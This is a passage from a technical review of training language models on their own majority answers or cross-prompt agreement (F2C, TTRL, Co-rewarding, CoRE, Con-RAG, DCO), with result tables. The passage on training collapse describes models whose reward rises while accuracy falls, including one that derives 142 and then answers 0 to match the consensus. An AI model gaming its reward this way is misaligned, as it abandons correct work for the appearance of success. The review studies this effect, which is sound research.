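| Winogrande | 100.0% | 57.60 | 64.98 | +10.55 |
| WSC | 91.6% | 38.71 | 41.68 | −0.71 |
| HellaSwag | 67.7% | 37.83 | 70.28 | +34.85 |
| CB | 78.6% | 35.82 | 31.81 | +0.11 |
| WIC | 99.6% | 1.20 | 9.99 | −1.46 |

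The numbers of labels and prompts often guarantee a majority. Story Cloze and Winogrande have two labels and five prompts, so some label always gets at least three votes. HellaSwag has four labels and four prompts, so a strict majority needs three matching votes but isn't guaranteed.

About half of the majority labels on WIC could be correct, even though their F1 was only 1.20 out of 100. If the correct answer is "yes" to half of the nearly 1,000 questions, that score corresponds to about three correct "yes" majorities, with "no" as the majority answer almost everywhere else. Training on these labels would teach the model to give the same answer to every question.

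Label quality explains part of the pattern. CB, WSC and WIC had some of the worst majority labels, and Qwen gained almost nothing or lost accuracy on all three. It improved clearly on COPA, Story Cloze and RTE, where the labels were good. HellaSwag is an exception. Its majority labels scored lower than those on WSC, but it had by far the largest gain.

The validation questions also differ from the test questions. Hejabi and colleagues drew them from each dataset's training data and used the official validation set as the test set. On ANLI R2, the majority labels scored 69.33 on the validation questions, while the average prompt scored 32.31 on the test questions. Voting can improve on a single prompt, but a gap this wide suggests the validation questions were easier.

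### When a majority is enough

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) works out how spread out a model's wrong answers must be for its majority answer to be reliable. Suppose the most common wrong answer never has more than 1/L of the total probability that the model gives to wrong answers. Then no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/L, so any answer with a higher probability must be correct.

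F2C accepts any answer with more than half of the votes. By this rule, that cutoff is safe only if L is at least 2. A two-label task has only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and no majority can guarantee correctness. Six of the 11 datasets have two labels. A vote among four or five prompts also gives only a rough estimate of the model's underlying probabilities over many wordings, which are what the rule applies to.

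More labels help only if the errors scatter. On HellaSwag, L could be as high as 3, but even labels with at least three of four votes scored only 37.83, so the prompts must often have agreed on the same wrong ending.

Khanbayov and Kurban measured L for three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A program drew each dataset as eight charts with different colours, fonts and plotting software, so the right answer was known and was the same for all eight. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50. At those values, an answer would have needed between 67% and 75% of the probability to be safe.

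They then fine-tuned a model on its own majority answers across the redrawn charts. Accuracy fell in all five runs, by varying amounts. Their explanation is that as the model learns to repeat its majority answer, its wrong answers also become more consistent, so agreement becomes a worse sign of correctness. Charts differ from reworded text, so this result doesn't predict what F2C will do on a given dataset. But it shows that the same kind of target can lower accuracy even when every version of the question has exactly the same answer.

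### The HellaSwag puzzle

Qwen's F1 on HellaSwag reached 70.28 after training on majority answers whose measured F1 was 37.83. If training had simply made every prompt give the base model's majority answer, F1 should have been close to 37.83.

The difference between the data splits is unlikely to explain the 32-point gap. The untrained model's average test score was 35.43, close to the majority labels' score on the validation questions, so the test questions don't look much easier. The divergence terms can't explain the gap either, since training with the majority loss alone gave a score of 67.64.

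More likely, Qwen already had the ability and these prompts failed to bring it out. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the 3-billion-parameter model a score of 74.6 on HellaSwag. That score isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a different test set-up and the version without instruction tuning, but it suggests that a model of this kind can reach 70.28 and that 35.43 is unusually low. All four prompts scored badly, with a standard deviation of only 2.20 points, so the problem was not caused by one bad wording.

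Training on full endings, even wrong ones, may have adapted the model to the task. The self-distillation control from 2022 supports this, since it produced most of T0-3B's gain on HellaSwag without using other prompts' answers. Noisy labels can also teach a model the right pattern if the errors are less regular than the correct answers. If the votes are retaken as the model changes, the labels will improve with it.

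If most of the gain came from adapting to the task rather than from the majority vote, a model trained on each prompt's own answers might have gained almost as much. Hejabi and colleagues did not run that control, so it is unclear whether the vote caused the largest single gain in their experiment.

Llama gained less on the same dataset, rising from 24.16, about the level of guessing among four endings, to 39.64. On Story Cloze, Qwen again scored higher than the majority labels it was trained on, but by a smaller margin (96.32 versus 89.18).

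### Other datasets and unseen prompts

Training on one dataset usually improved results on others, which suggests that it did more than change the answers to the training questions. Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen on each of eight datasets in turn and tested it on the ten others, giving 80 pairs. F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.61 and 7.49 points.

| Trained on | Average change in F1 | F1 rose / fell | Average change in P_o | P_o rose / fell |
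|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | +11.84 | 10 / 0 | +7.35 | 8 / 2 |
| Story Cloze | +11.18 | 10 / 0 | +7.27 | 7 / 3 |
| ANLI R1 | +9.43 | 10 / 0 | +8.73 | 7 / 3 |
| RTE | +8.08 | 10 / 0 | +5.94 | 8 / 2 |
| Winogrande | +7.82 | 10 / 0 | +8.88 | 9 / 1 |
| ANLI R2 | +5.54 | 10 / 0 | +6.89 | 8 / 2 |
| ANLI R3 | +4.21 | 7 / 3 | +6.80 | 9 / 1 |
| HellaSwag | +2.81 | 7 / 3 | +8.07 | 8 / 2 |

Training on COPA, with only 300 questions, produced the largest average F1 gain. As with T0 in 2022, the model seems to have learned something general about answering such prompts. The averages for different sources aren't strictly comparable, because each excludes the dataset used for training. The HellaSwag row, for instance, excludes the large gain available on HellaSwag itself.

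The counts also show that the two measures are loosely connected. F1 rose while agreement fell in at least 13 pairs, and agreement rose while F1 fell in between three and six.

The success rate is probably inflated. Hejabi and colleagues left out CB, WSC and WIC as training sets because F2C had performed badly on them, though they kept them as tests. Someone without labels might not know which datasets to leave out, and models trained on WIC's near-constant labels could have performed much worse on other datasets.

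The team also tested the trained model on prompt templates it had not seen. For each round of ANLI, they held out the last five of 15 templates and trained on the first five or ten. For RTE, they trained on five of ten templates and tested on the other five. Scores on the held-out templates generally improved, most of all on ANLI R1, but F1 on ANLI R3 fell slightly with ten training templates.

The team reports that ANLI R3 recovered with 15 templates and that RTE kept improving with more than five. These results don't test unseen wordings. ANLI has only 15 templates and RTE only ten, so the larger training sets must have included held-out templates.

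### Inside the model

Training might raise agreement by changing only the final answers, or by making the model process different wordings in the same way. To find out, Hejabi and colleagues measured how similar Qwen's final hidden states were across different prompts for the same question. The final hidden state is the list of numbers from which the model produces the first word of its answer. Similarity rose on ten of the 11 datasets, by an average of 0.040 on a scale where 1 means the states point in the same direction. Winogrande had the largest increase, from 0.805 to 0.975.

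Similarity would also rise if the model stopped telling questions apart, so the team measured how far apart the average states for different correct labels were, and how far individual questions were from their own label's average. On RTE, the distance between labels grew from 0.028 to 0.032, and the distance within labels shrank from 0.022 to 0.018. On the three rounds of ANLI, the distance between labels grew by only about 0.001, while the distance within labels shrank by 0.003 to 0.008.

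That is good evidence against complete collapse on those four datasets. It provides little evidence about the others, where a label is often just the position of an option and questions with the same label have nothing else in common. CB, which uses the same kind of labels as ANLI, did less well, with the distance between its labels shrinking from 0.018 to 0.015. The analysis also covered only Qwen, so it doesn't show whether Llama collapsed on Winogrande.

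### Where labels still enter

F2C's loss uses no correct labels, but Hejabi and colleagues needed them to choose checkpoints by validation F1. Their labelled validation sets contained 56 to 1,000 questions. For Story Cloze, they used more labelled questions for validation (1,000) than unlabelled questions for training (871).

They also chose the method's seven settings separately for each dataset, from a small set of manual configurations. The threshold for a confident unanimous vote ranges from 0.5 on HellaSwag to 12 for Qwen on WIC, where Llama's threshold was 0.65. At 12, the majority label has to be about 160,000 times as probable as the runner-up under a typical prompt. A user without labels would have no obvious way to choose these settings.

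Selecting checkpoints by F1 doesn't always guard against collapse. When two labels are equally common, a model that gets 60% of the questions right for each label has a binary F1 of 60, but a model that always gives the positive label has an F1 of 66.7. If the validation score for Winogrande was binary F1, selecting by it could have favoured a collapsed checkpoint.

On datasets with bad majority labels, however, the rule probably prevented larger losses. Training Qwen fully towards its majority answers on WIC would have pushed its F1 close to zero. Instead, F1 fell from 11.45 to 9.99 and agreement rose by only two points, which suggests the chosen checkpoint had not moved far from the base model. Results on CB and WSC also changed little. Without labelled questions, a user could have kept training on those datasets and seen agreement rise without knowing that F1 was falling.

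## Rewarding the majority answer again and again

F2C trains a model to write the majority answer under every prompt. Another group of methods also uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label, but trains by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, set the usual pattern:

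1. Sample several answers to each question in a batch, typically between 8 and 64.
2. Find the most common final answer.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every sample that ends in that answer, and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model so that rewarded samples become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat, taking a new vote from the updated model.

The update usually subtracts the average reward for a question from each sample's reward. If five of eight samples give the majority answer, the average reward is 0.625, so each of the five scores +0.375 and each of the other three scores −0.625. If all eight agree, every score is zero and the question has no effect.

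In most of this work, all the samples answer a single prompt and differ only because the model's word choice is partly random. The results therefore apply to agreement across prompts only by analogy, except where a method also rewords the questions. The tasks also differ, since most are mathematics problems in which the model writes out its reasoning and ends with a number instead of choosing among a few labels.

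### The favourite answer takes over

For a single question, the reward pushes the model's favourite answer towards a probability of 1, as He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove. Let p be the favourite's current probability, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The model that best balances reward against penalty gives the favourite a probability of

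p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the favourite's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). A real update goes only part of the way, but in the same direction.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the favourite starts at 60%, and each round doubles its odds.

| Rounds | Probability of the favourite | Accuracy if the favourite is right | Accuracy if it is wrong | Chance that two samples agree |
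|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 25% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 92% | 92% | 8% | 86% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% | 2% | 96% |

Agreement among samples rises identically in both cases.

The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, but it can change when each vote uses few samples. If the model gives one of two answers with a probability of 60%, the other answer wins a vote among three samples 35% of the time. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) shows that, with three-sample votes, the average change in the log-odds of an answer with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). This is 0.048 at p = 0.6, −0.048 at p = 0.4 and zero at p = 0.5. The more likely answer still gains on average, but when the two probabilities are close, a few votes won by the less likely answer can make it the more likely one.

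TTRL has also done more than make a model settle on its original majority answer to each question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's single samples were also more accurate on average than the original majority answers. Like Qwen on HellaSwag, the model became more accurate than its own pseudo-labels, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others.

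### Early gains, then a fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with correct labels. Early in training, the majority-vote version matched or beat the other on three test sets of competition problems. Later, its reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, and its rewards agreed less and less often with those that correct labels would have given.

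The team varied four training settings across five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

He et al. call the collapse inevitable, but their results don't establish that. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model with extra training on worked solutions, stayed more than 80% accurate throughout its run, though it might have collapsed in a longer one.

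*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a collapsed model can write. Asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model correctly calculates 109 + 33 = 142, then gives 0 as its final answer. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model pursuing consensus over the answer it has just derived. If a model ended every solution with 0, every solution would match the majority answer and be rewarded, much as a constant label gives perfect agreement in swarm distillation.

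Wrong pseudo-labels seem to cause the fall. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using majority votes as labels and saw the same rise and fall. When they repeated the training but ignored the questions on which the vote was wrong, performance stayed stable. Finding those questions requires correct labels, so unsupervised training cannot use this remedy.

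The number of questions also matters. He et al. trained for 600 steps on question sets of different sizes, keeping the batch size the same. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while correctness fell. In a more extreme test, they chose 32 questions for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to all of them, yet its accuracy improved on two other sets of problems.

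### What happens to individual questions

To see whether training corrects a model's mistakes or only makes its existing answers more likely, He and colleagues trained the same Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time. Training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct in only three cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the answer that was already most likely became more so. The experiment rewarded low entropy, meaning outputs that the model itself gave a high probability, so it is only indirect evidence about majority votes.

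The team also trained the model separately on six problems for which the reward mostly favoured wrong solutions. Each time, the model's answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. But its answers to the same two problems had also become right when it trained on them directly, so they were probably close to changing already.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems as models were rewarded for giving the majority answer. Across three models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models solved 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They got worse at another 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7%.

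The last two figures make the harm look larger than it is. A problem counts as learned only if the model starts with essentially no ability to solve it, so large improvements on problems it could already solve some of the time don't count. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but Lin and colleagues count only 0.4% of the problems as learned and 0.8% as degraded.

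The losses were much larger for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. By the same count, 53.8% of its MATH-500 problems got worse, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems that ended up degraded or always wrong, the right answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the final third. On many questions, the model therefore didn't settle on its original majority answer, contrary to the assumption in the proof for a single question.

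### Taking the label from another wording

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by rewording the questions, which brings their method closest to consistency training across prompts. Qwen3-32B, a larger model than any they trained, rewrites each question. The model being trained then answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other.

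If most samples give 12 for the original and 15 for the reworded version, training rewards 15 on the original and 12 on the reworded version. The swap resembles the shuffled targets of swarm distillation, except that each target is a single answer rather than a set of probabilities. An answer is now rewarded only if it wins the majority under the other wording. This makes errors that depend on one wording harder to reinforce, but an error that appears under both still gets the full reward.

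Zhang and colleagues also trained models without the swap, so each version of a question used its own majority vote. The table gives the unweighted average accuracy on four mathematics tests (MATH500, GSM8K, AMC and AIME24) after training on 7,500 questions from the MATH dataset.

| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Original questions, own votes | 58.6 | 38.8 |
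| Reworded questions, own votes | 58.9 | 38.2 |
| Both versions, own votes | 59.8 | 40.0 |
| Both versions, swapped votes | 60.3 | 40.9 |
| Original questions, correct labels | 60.3 | 39.7 |

Compared with plain majority voting, the full method gained 1.68 points for Qwen and 2.03 for Llama. Adding the reworded questions accounted for 1.13 and 1.18 of those points, and swapping the votes added the other 0.55 and 0.85. Zhang and colleagues see the swap as the key to stability, but it had a small effect on these final scores. The scores have no error bars, and AIME24 has only 30 questions.

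The gains over the untrained Qwen model are weak evidence that majority voting in particular helps. The untrained model scored 72.4% on MATH500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, a set of much easier school problems. It probably could already solve most of the GSM8K problems but failed to give its answers in the expected form. Every kind of training in the study raised its GSM8K score by at least 49 points.

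Rewording also didn't reliably prevent collapse. The swapped-vote method still collapsed on a second training set of about 14,100 questions. Compared with plain majority voting, its average score on the four tests was 0.5 points lower for Qwen3-8B-Base, but 4.2 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.1 points higher for Llama.

Another version of Co-rewarding uses no rewording and takes its votes from a slowly updated copy of the model. It stayed stable on both training sets. On the larger one, its average was 2.9 to 7.1 points higher than the rewording version's for all three models. Taking labels from a slowly updated copy therefore seems to protect against collapse better than rewording the prompt does.

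### Why wrong votes can cancel out

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues published an explanation for the early gains. Each update combines the effects of many questions, so the errors largely cancel if each wrong vote pushes the model's weights in a different direction. The useful effects of correct votes add up, because better reasoning on one problem tends to help with others.

The formula for adding vectors makes this precise. Picture each question's contribution as an arrow of length 1, and let ρ be the average cosine between two arrows. The total of B arrows has a length of

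√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ)).

With 256 questions and no common direction (ρ = 0), the total has length 16. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.022 for updates based on correct labels, on questions where the majority was right. That gives a total length of about 41. The errors from wrong votes had a ρ of at most 0.0004 before training, about what random rewards would produce.

The team compared the majority-vote update with the update from correct labels on the same samples, using five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for noise from the limited number of questions, they found cosines between the two updates of 0.997 to 1.013, where 1 means the same direction. Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. A question's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions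 had a wrong majority, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

In another test, the team changed some of the correct rewards, either by flipping them at random or by marking the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

| Source of errors | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
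| Flips by length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |

Random errors were harmless, but the same share of errors was very damaging when they followed a common rule. Majority votes also gave few wrong rewards here, which helped.

Wilson and colleagues checked whether the effect carries over to new problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of these (19.7%), about three times as many as repeated sampling would change by chance. It also made 4.4% of the correct majority answers wrong.

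This is good evidence that votes on some questions can correct the answers to others, but training on correct labels still worked better. Across all of MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single sample by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for correct labels. It raised the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 samples by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for correct labels. Most of the benefit of training on majority votes therefore came from making single samples as accurate as the majority answer was before training.

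The runs were also short, and collapse can take hundreds of steps. The errors were already adding up slightly faster than random ones would. Errors that cancel at first may later start to point in the same direction, for example when the model begins giving many questions the same final answer. That would make these results consistent with the finding that ignoring wrong votes prevents collapse.

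Ding models how such a common direction could grow. In the model, some weights make the same answer more likely on every question. Each vote for that answer strengthens them, whereas the weights specific to one question are updated only by that question. With more questions in the training set, the answer to each one settles more slowly, so the common direction has longer to grow. This would explain why He and colleagues saw collapse only with larger training sets. In a small transformer, Ding prevented collapse by removing the common direction, and restoring the direction brought collapse back.

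Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions because errors on repeated questions may accumulate. In experiments by He and colleagues, however, the small training sets were the stable ones, even though they repeat their questions most. Repetition may entrench wrong answers to the training questions without spreading errors to other questions, as happened with the 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong.

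### Which answer a question settles on

While Wilson and colleagues study the combined update, Hwang, Park and colleagues, in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (November 2026), track how the answers to each question compete. They trained three small models on ten-option multiple-choice questions, using majority votes on a single answer letter. They counted a question as locked in when one letter reached a probability of 95%.

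If two letters start close together, the luck of the first few votes usually decides between them. In the simplest version of the theory, each letter's score changes independently, and the runner-up wins with a probability of

1 − Φ(g/s),

where g is the favourite's initial lead, s measures the noise in the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up wins 31% of the time if the lead is half the noise, 16% if they are equal, and 2% if the lead is twice the noise. Smaller training steps reduce s, so they make the favourite safer, whether it is right or wrong.

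This simple version predicted real training badly. The letters share weights, so lowering the score of an unlikely letter can also lower the score of one of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these links before training and simulated the contest for each question. They compared the forecasts with those of a statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes. The simulation's Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast, was between 0.117 and 0.159, which was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than the fitted model's. The simulation's probabilities were less reliable as exact percentages, and the team doesn't claim that they are well calibrated.

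The method needs no labels, so it can predict which answer will win the vote but not whether that answer is right. For the smaller Qwen model, the favourite was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. On those questions, accuracy would improve if the runner-up won the vote by chance.

Both new accounts imply that the original majority answer doesn't fully determine the result and that training on one question affects the answers to others. They conflict on what that effect is and on whether the model can recover from a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues found that training on other questions could correct a wrong majority answer. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the original majority answer ended up as the final answer on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question alone. Answers that settled early made the model more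 likely to choose the same letters on the remaining questions, whether or not those letters were correct. None of the 1,792 answers that locked in during the longer runs later changed.

The results conflict partly because the two teams measured different things. The corrected problems in the first study were not in the training set, so repeated voting had not locked in their answers. For the locked questions in the second study, one letter had 95% of the votes, and the model kept choosing it.

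The form of the answers probably matters too. Rewarding "B" on one question can make "B" more likely on every other, while rewarding 142 does little on a problem with a different answer. Letters therefore give errors a common direction, which Wilson and colleagues say stops them from cancelling. Most tests of swarm distillation and F2C also used a few labels that recur across questions, so their errors may cancel less well than errors in mathematics. Neither study tested this explanation.

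### Rescuing an outvoted answer

A majority vote can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because a small sample misrepresents which answer is most likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors and note that the first is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision. Their method only makes training more cautious where the sampled vote is unreliable.

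*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, August 2026) tries to correct the most common answer when it is wrong, using information that a vote ignores. The method groups 64 samples by final answer and scores each group by its size, how similar its members' reasoning is, and how confident the model was when writing them. A smaller group can win if its reasoning is more alike and the model was more confident in it.

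Suppose 8 samples give the right answer and 24 give the same wrong one. Without confidence scores, the right group wins only if its members resemble one another at least (24 − 1)/(8 − 1) ≈ 3.3 times as much as those in the wrong group. With the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon observed, the required ratio drops below 1. The method still can't verify which group is correct. It relies on right answers having higher confidence on average, so it fails when wrong answers have high confidence.

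The experiments covered seven models and six sets of questions, for 42 combinations, with three runs each. CoRE raised accuracy by an average of 21.7 points over the untrained models, and plain majority voting raised it by 20.4. CoRE scored higher than majority voting in 27 combinations, lower in 13 and the same in two.

CoRE helped most consistently on harder mathematics, where the correct answer is more likely to be in the minority. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.9% with CoRE, compared with 50.7% with majority voting. On the full set, CoRE scored lower than majority voting for six of the seven models, though often by less than a point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 37.4% with CoRE and 42.0% with majority voting.

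## Agreement across retrieved documents, languages and spellings of the input

Most of the experiments so far changed only the wording of a question. According to co-training theory, agreement is better evidence of correctness when the versions carry different information. Retrieved documents and translations meet that condition better than rewordings do, and different ways of splitting the same text into tokens meet it less well.

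### Different documents for the same question

Many systems answer questions by retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents related to the question and a language model writes an answer based on them. Rewording the question can therefore also change which documents the model receives. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measured this with a search program that returned five Wikipedia passages per question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the average overlap between the passages for two paraphrases was 32.5%, or roughly two or three passages in common out of five.

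The paper's method, Con-RAG, uses reinforcement learning to make the answers more alike. The model writes g answers to each of n paraphrases, using the documents found for that paraphrase. The reward for answer j to paraphrase i is its average similarity to the answers to all the other paraphrases:

r_ij = Σ_(u≠i) Σ_m sim(o_ij, o_um) / ((n − 1)g),

where o_um is answer m to paraphrase u. The similarity measure is BLEU, a score for word overlap that comes from machine translation. Training used six paraphrases with four answers each, and compared each answer with only three others to save computation.

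For one-word answers, the similarity is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. If 60% of the answers to the other paraphrases are "Paris" and 40% are "Lyon", then "Paris" gets a reward of 0.6 and "Lyon" gets 0.4. TTRL would give them 1 and 0, so this reward is a softer form of majority voting.

Con-RAG can also reward correct answers, but the team ran it without that reward on three datasets. Two of them were ELI5, which asks for simple explanations, and Natural Questions, which contains real search queries. A language model judged whether pairs of answers agreed, and it also judged accuracy on these two datasets.

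| Dataset | Model | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 3B | 73.0 → 79.0 | 42.0 → 51.5 (exact match) |
| ELI5 | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74.0 → 78.0 (judged) |
| ELI5 | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.3 → 42.8 | 38.0 → 58.0 (judged) |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61.0 → 59.0 (judged) |

Agreement rose in all four runs and accuracy rose in three, but the accuracy gains are weaker than they look. On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 9.5 points, but the share of outputs containing the correct answer rose only from 58.0% to 59.0%. Most of the exact-match gain probably came from leaving out extra words, which the reward encourages because words that other answers lack reduce the overlap.

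These scores also cover only the original wording. The base model scored higher on the paraphrases, at 64.3% on the looser measure. The small gain on the original wording may therefore reflect accuracy on one weak prompt rising toward accuracy on the others.

Qwen's 20-point gain on ELI5 has a similar problem. The untrained model's score rose from 38% to 52% when it chose words with moderate randomness instead of always taking the most probable one. Llama's four-point gain is hard to judge without error bars. Most of the study's accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests tests of about 100 questions, so the gain may amount to four questions. The two-point loss on Natural Questions is just as uncertain.

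None of these rewards used labels, but the TriviaQA run did use them to write paraphrases. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the paraphrases, and for short-answer questions the team gave it the correct answer so that the meaning would not change. On HotpotQA, another short-answer dataset, the base model's exact match was 36.4% on paraphrases written with the answer and 27.4% on those written without it. One paraphrase written without the answer changed a question about a person's nationality into one about ethnic background. The ELI5 and Natural Questions paraphrases did not use correct answers, so those runs test unsupervised training better.

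### Why accuracy might have risen

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* offers two explanations for the gains. One is that seeing many versions of each question teaches the model to ignore the wording. The other is the familiar premise that right answers recur more often than wrong ones, including across different documents.

The first explanation fits the results poorly. Rewording the questions lowered the base models' accuracy only slightly. Llama, for example, scored 74.0% on the original ELI5 questions and 71.3% on the paraphrases. The team also tested each trained Llama model on the other long-answer dataset. The model trained on Natural Questions had higher agreement on ELI5 than the base model (69.5% against 62.8%) with the same accuracy, while the model trained on ELI5 had higher agreement on Natural Questions (56.8% against 53.2%) but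 was four points less accurate. If ignoring the wording had made the models more accurate, their accuracy on the other dataset should have risen along with their agreement.

The second explanation implies that agreement should be most useful where the retrieved documents differ most. On Natural Questions, agreement rose most, from 41.5% to 55.2%, on questions whose paraphrases retrieved few documents in common, but accuracy over the whole dataset did not improve. A more direct test is to check whether answers that agree are right more often than the rest.

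Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) had already made that check for a different pair of prompts in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. One prompt asks for an answer, and the other asks the same model whether that answer is right. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li and colleagues collected both kinds of reply from Alpaca-30B, an early open model. They then discarded the contradictory pairs and trained the model on the consistent ones, without using labels.

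Over six tasks, one round of training raised agreement from 65.1% to 85.9%. The average score of the model's answers rose from 63.9 to 76.4, and the accuracy of its checks rose from 79.9% to 87.2%. Training on all the pairs had almost no effect on agreement or on the answers' scores, so most of the gain came from filtering out the contradictory pairs.

The filter worked because it selected better answers. On arithmetic, 83% of the answers in consistent pairs were right, compared with 66% of all answers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, the figures were 42.7% and 39.3%, and training slightly lowered the accuracy of its answers. Two further rounds raised the larger model's agreement to 94.1%, but its average answer score fell slightly to 73.9.

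### Combining two languages

A model that knows a fact in English may get it wrong in Swahili. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced direct consistency optimization (DCO) to make a model's answers match across languages. Let ρ be the original model and π the trained one. For a question x with translation x′, the aim is to minimise

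KL(π(·|x) ‖ ρ(·|x)) − β E[log ρ(y′|x′)],

where y is an answer drawn from π and y′ is its translation. The first term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The second rewards answers that the original model considers likely in the other language, and β sets its weight. The best solution is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × ρ(y′|x′)^β.

With β = 1, this means multiplying the two probabilities for each answer and rescaling. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.3 in Swahili, and the rest goes to option B. The products are 0.27 for A and 0.07 for B, so A gets about 0.79 in both languages. This is higher than the plain average of 0.6 because multiplying gives more weight to the language in which the model is more confident.

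DCO reaches this solution by fitting the model's scores for the possible answers directly to the target. The target comes from the original model and stays fixed, whereas the targets in swarm distillation change during training. Collapse should therefore be less likely, because giving the same answer to every question would not minimise the loss unless the original model already did so.

Liu and colleagues compared DCO with CALM, an earlier method that trains the model towards the majority answer across languages. Neither uses labels in training. They tested both on MMMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, in 12 languages. They measured agreement with RankC, which compares how the model ranks the options in two languages, so it is not directly comparable with P_o. The table shows changes from the base model, in points.

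| Model | DCO: RankC | DCO: English accuracy | DCO: other languages | CALM: RankC | CALM: English accuracy | CALM: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

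DCO raised both agreement and accuracy for every model. CALM raised agreement for every model too, but lowered English accuracy for four of the five.

Confidence may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen2.5 14B's answers, which is higher when the model is less certain. It averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. An uncertain wrong answer has little effect on a product of probabilities but counts fully in a majority vote. The ideal DCO solution would score 77.0%, higher than the base model in any single language. The trained model came close in English, at 76.5%, but averaged 67.7% in the other languages.

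### When one language is much weaker

Multiplying probabilities works badly if the model gives high probability to wrong answers in the weaker language. Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested scored close to chance in Swahili, so the team trained on English and Swahili with three different weightings. RankC was 49.4 before training.

| Weighting | RankC after | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
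|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59.2 | −4.80 | +2.29 |
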